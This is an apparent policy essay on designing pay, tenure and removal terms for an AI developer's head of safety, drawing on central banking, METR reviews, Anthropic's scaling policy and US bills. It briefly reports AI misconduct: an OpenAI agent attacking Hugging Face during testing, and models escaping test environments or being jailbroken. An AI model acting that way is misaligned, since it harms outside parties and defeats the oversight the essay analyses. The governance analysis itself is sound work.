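With a rise of 10 percent, the break-even chance of disaster is about 9 percent. If the disaster would only halve the share price, the break-even chance is about 18 percent. A larger holding doesn't change these figures, because it raises the gain and the loss in proportion. A company therefore can't make its head of AI safety more careful by handing out more shares.

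The shares in this example would reward releasing a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk few people would want a company to take. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, however much outsiders suffer. The defence of equity is stronger for harms that are likely and that the company will have to pay for, such as those behind the wrongful death lawsuits OpenAI faced in 2025.

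### Paying risk evaluators in cash

People who worry about this conflict have proposed paying risk evaluators, the staff who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, in cash instead of shares. A head of AI safety paid this way would lose no money directly by calling for a delay. Anthropic already applies this principle to its trustees and to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or work under anyone who does. The scaling policy sets no such condition for the officer who approves those reports.

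One argument for paying evaluators in shares is that it makes their warnings more believable. If someone with $3 million at stake says that the company should stop, colleagues can see that they mean it. A well-run company would judge the warning on the evidence, but real companies may well be swayed by how much the person stands to lose. However, this helps only when an evaluator gives a warning, and nobody sees the warnings that an evaluator decided not to give.

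Another objection is that engineers may come to see evaluators on special terms as outsiders and be less willing to accept costly decisions from them. This would do more harm to a head of AI safety who relies on persuasion than to one with a firm veto.

Cost is a weaker objection. An experienced researcher at a leading developer receives around $600,000 a year in shares, by one rough estimate. Paying 50 evaluators that amount in cash instead would cost $30 million a year, and Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Evaluators who expect the share price to rise might want more than the shares are worth now, but Anthropic could afford even three times as much.

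Deciding whom the rule should cover is harder. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the officer, so paying only the officer in cash would still leave one of the two decision-makers with wealth that depends on the share price. A new officer may also hold years of shares from an earlier job at the company, and cash pay would change little unless the officer sold them. Before a company lists, employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. Researchers might also hesitate to take a safety post if it meant giving up shares that their colleagues keep.

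A more radical idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award them a very large prize. Only people with other income could afford to take the job, and whoever supported them in the meantime could influence their judgement. It would also be hard to prove that a warning was right if the company acted on it and nothing bad happened.

Of these options, paying in cash seems best, at least for people whose main job is to judge risk. It wouldn't stop a chief executive from replacing a head of AI safety who said no too often, which proposals for protected tenure try to prevent. It also wouldn't reward good judgement, because someone who approved a dangerous model after a careless look would earn as much as someone who studied it for a month and found the danger.

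## Writing the contract for a head of AI safety: pay, tenure and removal

The simplest way to copy New Zealand's law would be to dismiss or fine a head of AI safety after a serious failure, such as a model helping somebody carry out a deadly attack. Suppose a careful head faces a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year and a careless one 3 percent. These figures, and the dollar amounts that follow from them, are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

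| | Careful head | Careless head |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure in a year | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| Chance of a five-year term without one | 95 percent | 86 percent |

Most heads of AI safety, careful or careless, would finish a term with a clean record. A clean year is only about 2 percent more likely under a careful head than under a careless one, so it is very weak evidence of care. A board that began with even odds would need about 113 clean years to reach ten-to-one odds that its head was careful. By contrast, a central bank governor's five-year term produces twenty quarterly inflation figures.

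A failure is better evidence, because it triples the odds that the head was careless. But if half of all heads are careful and companies dismiss every head who has a failure, about a quarter of those they dismiss will have been careful but unlucky.

A fine large enough to make the head take care would be more than most people could pay. Suppose taking care costs the head the equivalent of $200,000 a year in effort, lost share gains and arguments with colleagues, and carelessness adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a failure. By the formula used earlier for bankers, the fine would have to be $200,000 ÷ 0.02, or $10 million, which is 18 years of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Some long-serving employees own enough shares to pay it, but a co-founder with billions might hardly notice the loss. Even a careful head would expect to lose $100,000 a year through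 bad luck, and would want a higher salary to cover it.

A workable contract therefore has to measure something that happens more often than disasters. The main candidates are incidents, compliance with the safety framework, outside ratings and forecasts.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI developer can count the times a user gets past a safeguard or a model leaves its test environment. These events are much more common than disasters. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups referred to a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" that summer (ARI 2026).

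The developer controls this incident count, because its staff decide what to look for, what qualifies as an incident and, in many cases, whether to tell anyone. A head of AI safety who wanted a low number could monitor less.

A performance measure can be wrong even when nobody cheats. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A head of AI safety who was paid a bonus for few incidents would have collected it during those months, and would then have lost money by admitting the problem.

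Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) praises Anthropic for revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He assumes that it isn't leaving out the worst. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but he wouldn't have expected Anthropic to disclose them all voluntarily. If each disclosed mistake cut somebody's pay, Anthropic would probably disclose less next time.

A safer contract would penalise only the incidents that an outsider finds first. The head would then gain by looking hard for incidents and reporting them early. They could still bury the serious incidents under hundreds of trivial ones, as happened with Transocean's daily safety cards, so somebody independent would have to read the reports.

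### Compliance with the safety framework

Compliance is easier to check, because the company either ran the required tests before a release or didn't. But the company also writes the requirements and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, made in the six months since the previous report.

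*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes the larger change, in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. Anthropic would now delay development only if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Once a company withdraws a commitment, its head of AI safety can't be held to it, just as a governor can't be held to the original target after the minister widens it.

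Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and defended it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which describes in unusual detail, from an insider's perspective, how strict commitments affect the people who have to assess risk. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised its Responsible Scaling Officer.

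Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked well when its goals were hard but achievable. For requests about chemical and biological weapons, the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this protection without something very much like it.

Staff generally understood the next level to require protecting the models from theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought it fairly likely that their models would have the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally damaging. Declaring that a model had those capabilities would therefore have hurt the company badly. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare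 our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This is one person's recollection, and he offers it as a reason for loosening the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic officially gave the same reason, that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring it had reached a threshold. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter complained that other readers were ignoring the financial interests that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have in the company. Others objected that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a commitment, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of such decisions.

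Even so, his account of the pressure is believable, because the incentive he describes is obvious from the policy. His account also weakens the case for penalising the head personally. Under the old policy, an unwelcome finding would have hurt the company. If the head's own bonus or job had also depended on the finding, the pressure would presumably have been worse.

Karnofsky also reports a multitask problem. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make a model harder to steal. He thinks this focus was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull security improvements that would have helped against other threats.

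### Outside evaluators' ratings

An outside evaluator has less reason to reach a convenient answer. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026, and its findings show what an outside rating can add and how much the company still controls.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of its own progress. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

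Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

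METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out the most important uncertainty. METR found this omission by comparing two versions of the same claim, without waiting for a disaster.

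Using the rating to set pay would be much harder. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If a bonus depended on staying below 2, the choice of assumption could decide whether it was paid, and the head would have a reason to argue for whichever assumption gave the lowest figure.

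The company also controls the evidence. METR had generous access to test scores, internal data and researchers, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, who is again the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

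That may well be true, but a head of AI safety whose pay depended on the rating would have a second reason to redact. Anthropic even had the right to veto publication of an October review of a different section, but it didn't use that right or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that none of their conclusions changed in response to the company's comments.

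Outside review can still improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the public version of the report in the ways the updated review covered.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on several aspects of governance without needing their permission. In 2025, Wallsten reports, the best of seven leading companies got a C+, and none scored above a D for existential safety planning. But outside raters see less than evaluators with access to the company. The index also grades companies, so a new head of AI safety would start with the grade the company received under a predecessor.

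The ARI letter asked Congress to make audits both mandatory and independent. Independence matters more for a performance contract. If a company has to hire an auditor but can choose its own, it may prefer one known to be lenient.

### Forecasts of risk

The head could also state in advance how likely a failure is, and earn more for accurate forecasts. A common method charges for the square of each error. If the head gives a 3 percent chance and nothing happens, the error is 0.03; if the failure does happen, the error is 0.97. Under this rule, the best forecast for the head to give is the one they believe, and the average cost of giving a different one is:

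cost of misstating a risk = (stated chance − believed chance)²

Misstating the risk of a rare failure costs the head very little. Suppose the charge for a full unit of error is $10 million. A head who believes the risk is 3 percent but states 1 percent loses 0.0004 units on average, or $4,000. By comparison, approving a release on schedule was worth $300,000 to the head with $3 million in shares in the earlier example.

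Forecasts of more common events, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month, are more useful. The average penalty per forecast for stating 10 percent when the head believes the chance is 30 percent is a hundred times the penalty for stating 1 percent instead of 3, and the board learns the result within a month. A board could learn something about a head's judgement from fifty such questions a year.

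A head of AI safety who is judged on their forecasts may be able to control the events they forecast, for instance by giving the testers less time. They might also choose easy questions, so somebody else should set the questions. If an alarming forecast stops a release, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

### Working out who was responsible

Before penalising the head for a serious failure, the company would have to show that the head was at fault, since the chief executive may have overruled them. If the contract penalises the head anyway, they gain nothing by objecting. One remedy is to record the head's advice in writing before each release decision and give the board a copy. If the chief executive overrules the head and the release goes wrong, the penalty should fall on the chief executive.

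Many other people share the work, as Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak protections illustrates. Researchers developed the classifiers. Others had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap enough to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide which customers could have an exemption. Partner companies that serve the models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. A mistake at any of these points could let a dangerous request through.

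Sharing the work also requires a larger penalty. If the head's own carelessness adds only half a percentage point to the yearly risk because other teams control the rest, the penalty in the opening example rises from $10 million to $40 million.

Harm can also depend on users and other companies. A criminal might plan an attack with one developer's model and write the code with another's. Each developer's head of AI safety could truthfully say that the attack needed the other company's product.

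The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a simpler case, since OpenAI's own agent carried it out during testing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the attack surprised officials, and that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It still wasn't obvious who at OpenAI was responsible. The company replaced its head of safety systems in July, so a rule that removed "the head of AI safety" could have applied to more than one person.

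### The head who blocks everything

A governor who cares only about inflation lets a drought do its full damage to output. A head of AI safety who loses money only when something goes wrong would make a similar mistake. Suppose the head earns a flat salary and faces the $10 million penalty. Approving a release with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious failure costs them $10,000 on average, while refusing costs nothing, so they refuse however useful the model might be.

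In principle, the contract could also pay the head for each release they approve. They would then approve whenever the risk was below:

acceptable risk = reward for approving ÷ penalty for a failure

If a head of AI safety receives $100,000 for approving a release and pays a $10 million penalty if it fails seriously, they approve any release with less than a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. Whoever sets the two amounts therefore decides how much risk the company takes.

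Shares already reward the head for approving releases. In the earlier example, a head with $3 million in shares would gain from any release whose chance of disaster was below about 9 percent. Adding a $10 million penalty lowers that threshold to about 2.3 percent. Combining the two might produce sensible decisions, because shares alone lead to reckless approvals and a penalty alone leads to refusals. But a disaster that made the shares worthless would destroy much of the money the head needed to pay the penalty.

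It seems safer to leave out both, so that the head has no financial interest in the answer. The company then has to find somebody who cares about both preventing harm and releasing useful models. Walsh's contract similarly depended on the governor caring about output.

### The case for judging by results anyway

There is a good case for outcome-based terms, despite the arguments against them so far. Dismissal punishes one person, but it also changes who does the job next.

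In the opening example, a head who has just had a failure has a 25 percent chance of being careful, while a new one has a 50 percent chance. Replacing the head lowers next year's expected risk from 2.5 percent to 2 percent. When the possible harm is enormous, that reduction may matter much more than fairness to one well-paid person, and the company can get it without proving fault. The benefit is smaller if careless heads are rare. If 90 percent are careful, replacement lowers the risk only from 1.5 percent to 1.2 percent, and the company may lose the person who best understands what went wrong.

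Judging the head by results also counts mistakes that no checklist includes. AI developers revise their tests and thresholds every few months, so a head who follows the current procedure perfectly may still miss a new danger. A head who is judged by results has a reason to use everything they know, including what they couldn't explain to a reviewer. A large public disaster would also be visible even if the company had redacted an evaluator's evidence.

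Outcome-based terms also work better against outright recklessness. If careless heads faced a 20 percent yearly chance of a serious failure instead of 3 percent, only a third of them would finish five years with a clean record, and a penalty of about $1.05 million would deter them. So a record of failures may reveal a reckless head fairly quickly, even though it can't distinguish a good head from a mediocre one.

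But outcome-based terms give the head a reason to hide problems, and for the worst risks, dismissal would come only after people had been harmed. Reliable statistics on the head's performance would also require catastrophes that nobody wants. The most sensible compromise is the one the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's directors reached with Brash, in which a bad result triggers an inquiry that judges the person's conduct.

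### A draft contract

The terms below combine published proposals with inferences from central banking and banking.

| Lever | Term | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Flat cash instead of shares | Existing proposals for risk evaluators |
| Pay | A fifth held back for four years, and lost if the head conceals evidence | Inferred from UK bankers' deferral and clawback |
| Tenure | Protection from removal, appointment ratified by the board, separate funding | Caputo, who proposes it for safety teams |
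| Tenure | A fixed term of four years | Inferred from central bankers' terms and UK data on when bad decisions surface |
| Removal | Only for breach of duty, with an automatic inquiry after a serious failure | Inferred from the reviews of Brash |
| Removal | Consent from a body outside management | Inferred from McCallum's objection |

### Pay

If the company holds back a fifth of a $555,000 salary each year and keeps each amount for four years, the fund will reach $444,000. Deterring carelessness about rare failures would take $10 million, but $444,000 may be enough to deter concealment.

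Suppose hiding a worrying test result is worth $200,000 to the head, and an outside reviewer would discover it half the time. Hiding the result then raises the chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points instead of 2, so a $400,000 penalty is enough to offset the gain. The company can take the penalty out of pay it still holds, so it doesn't have to sue. If the head has left by the time the concealment is discovered, the company can still cancel whatever remains unpaid, and a clawback clause could cover the rest.

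The contract would have to define concealment carefully. Anthropic's August statement probably shouldn't count, because METR saw the private version and could object in public. A workable rule might penalise a head who knowingly keeps an important fact from the board or the outside reviewer. A separate rule could require the public version to give the same central estimate and range of uncertainty as the private one. A head who promptly reports their own mistake should keep the money, because otherwise the clause would discourage the candour that Mowshowitz praised.

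Karnofsky favours a milder incentive. Anthropic now publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, and he argues that people will still work hard to meet them if missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against staff in performance reviews. He admits that this incentive is weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models, and says it is an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

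He is probably right that a performance review is enough for a task such as finishing a safeguard by a certain date. But it is a poor way to reward judgement about releases, because the managers who write it may want the release themselves. Having to publish an explanation is also part of the incentive. When colleagues wanted to weaken a safeguard, Karnofsky often heard somebody point out that they would have to explain the change in the next public update.

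### Tenure

Caputo's proposal, published by Lawfare in 2024, is modeled on American independent agencies. The Federal Reserve's governors have staggered 14-year terms, so a single president can't quickly replace them all, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on the securities it owns instead of asking Congress for money. At OpenAI, by contrast, membership of the Safety Advisory Group rotated every year, which left little time to build experience.

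Caputo would give the protections listed in the table to OpenAI's preparedness team and advisory group, and have both report directly to the board or a similar body. With separate funding, their members could oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods. He cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that such teams won't survive unless someone with real power in the company's structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

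Caputo acknowledges that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go into beneficial products. American courts have also become less willing to accept agencies that the president can't control, for similar reasons. He still thinks protecting these teams is worthwhile in a company, where the profit motive and the public good diverge, but he expects outside regulation to remain necessary.

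The proposal covers groups, so applying it to a single head of AI safety extends it. One person is easier to hold responsible than a group, but also easier to pressure. A good arrangement might protect both the head and the senior evaluators, so that a company couldn't keep the head but dismiss everyone who supplies the evidence.

A four-year term would be much longer than the roughly 14 months OpenAI's first four safety heads lasted on average, so a head might still be in the job when an early mistake was discovered. A 14-year term would be far too long in a field that changes so quickly. If terms are renewable, management shouldn't decide whether to renew them, because a head hoping for a second term would have a reason to please management.

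Protection from removal also keeps bad heads in place. Using the opening figures, four years under a careless head rather than a careful one raises the chance of a serious failure from about 4 percent to about 11 percent. The causes for removal therefore have to include poor work as well as misconduct.

### Removal

The grounds for removal could include concealing evidence, approving a release without the required tests, ignoring a known warning and failing to use reasonable care and skill. They should also include repeatedly blocking releases for reasons an outside reviewer finds unreasonable, to deal with over-caution. A serious failure would start an inquiry but wouldn't be grounds for removal by itself.

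Enforcement is a harder problem, because the company that enforces the contract is also the one tempted to release a risky model. McCallum worried that a government would forgive a governor for inflation it secretly welcomed. A developer might similarly forgive a head who approved a profitable release that went wrong. It might also look for an excuse to dismiss a head who kept refusing to approve releases, and a long list of grounds for dismissal would make an excuse easier to find.

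Making dismissal expensive wouldn't help much. Paying out the rest of a four-year contract would cost about $2 million, which is trivial for a leading developer. Publicity is a better deterrent. The contract could require the company to give written reasons, let the head of safety reply, and publish both with only narrow redactions. But Lisa Cook's complaint about her White House hearing suggests that this procedure would be fair only if the people running it were fair.

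For that reason, somebody other than management should have to agree to the removal.

### Who should hold the contract

A trust is the candidate closest to what already exists. Anthropic could require the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust before removing the Responsible Scaling Officer, or let the trustees decide whether the officer forfeits deferred pay. The main weakness is that the founders and other shareholders may be able to overrule the Trust. Requiring a trust's consent would probably protect a head of AI safety in an ordinary disagreement, but not when the company's survival was at stake.

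An insurer that covered a developer for $1 billion of damage would have its own money at risk. With the opening figures, its expected yearly loss would be $10 million under a careful head and $30 million under a careless one. It could therefore charge $20 million a year more for the careless one, which would turn the risk of a rare failure into a yearly cost that the board couldn't ignore. The insurer could also raise the premium if the company dismissed its head of AI safety without a good reason.

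But the insurer has to work out whether the head is careful, and claims will help it as little as clean years helped the board. Even if it covered ten similar developers, it would need about 11 years without a claim to be reasonably sure that their heads were careful, so it too would have to rely on inspections. It would also cap its cover, so it would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Using insurance this way is an idea inferred from how premiums work, and it looks more promising for ordinary damage than for catastrophes.

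A regulator can consider the public's losses as well as the company's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
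| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills regulate companies and models, and none sets the pay, tenure or removal of a head of AI safety, but they would still change the job. If a regulator can block a release, it matters less that the head can veto one and more that the head provides honest information. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could claim compensation from the company without identifying the employee at fault.

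The act's sponsors want to go further than voluntary policies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs objects that companies currently write their own rules. The outline includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Penalties on the company avoid much of the limited liability problem, since a leading developer can pay far more than any employee. But they could also create the pressure Karnofsky described, because staff would know that an alarming finding might cost the company a lot of money. Government evaluators inside the company would partly guard against this, since they could reach their own findings.

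A regulator could protect the head without becoming their employer. Congress could require a developer to notify the regulator before removing its head of AI safety, and let the regulator interview that person in private. Hashim and colleagues do not describe such a provision, but it can be inferred from the bills' general approach. It would cost little and make it harder for a company to pass off the dismissal of a difficult head as a reorganisation. A stronger version would let the regulator veto the removal, but a government that wanted faster releases could then refuse to protect a cautious head, or press the regulator to accept a more compliant one.

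None of the three bills is law, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Leading developers will have outside auditors sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has told them to hire auditors by 31 December 2026.
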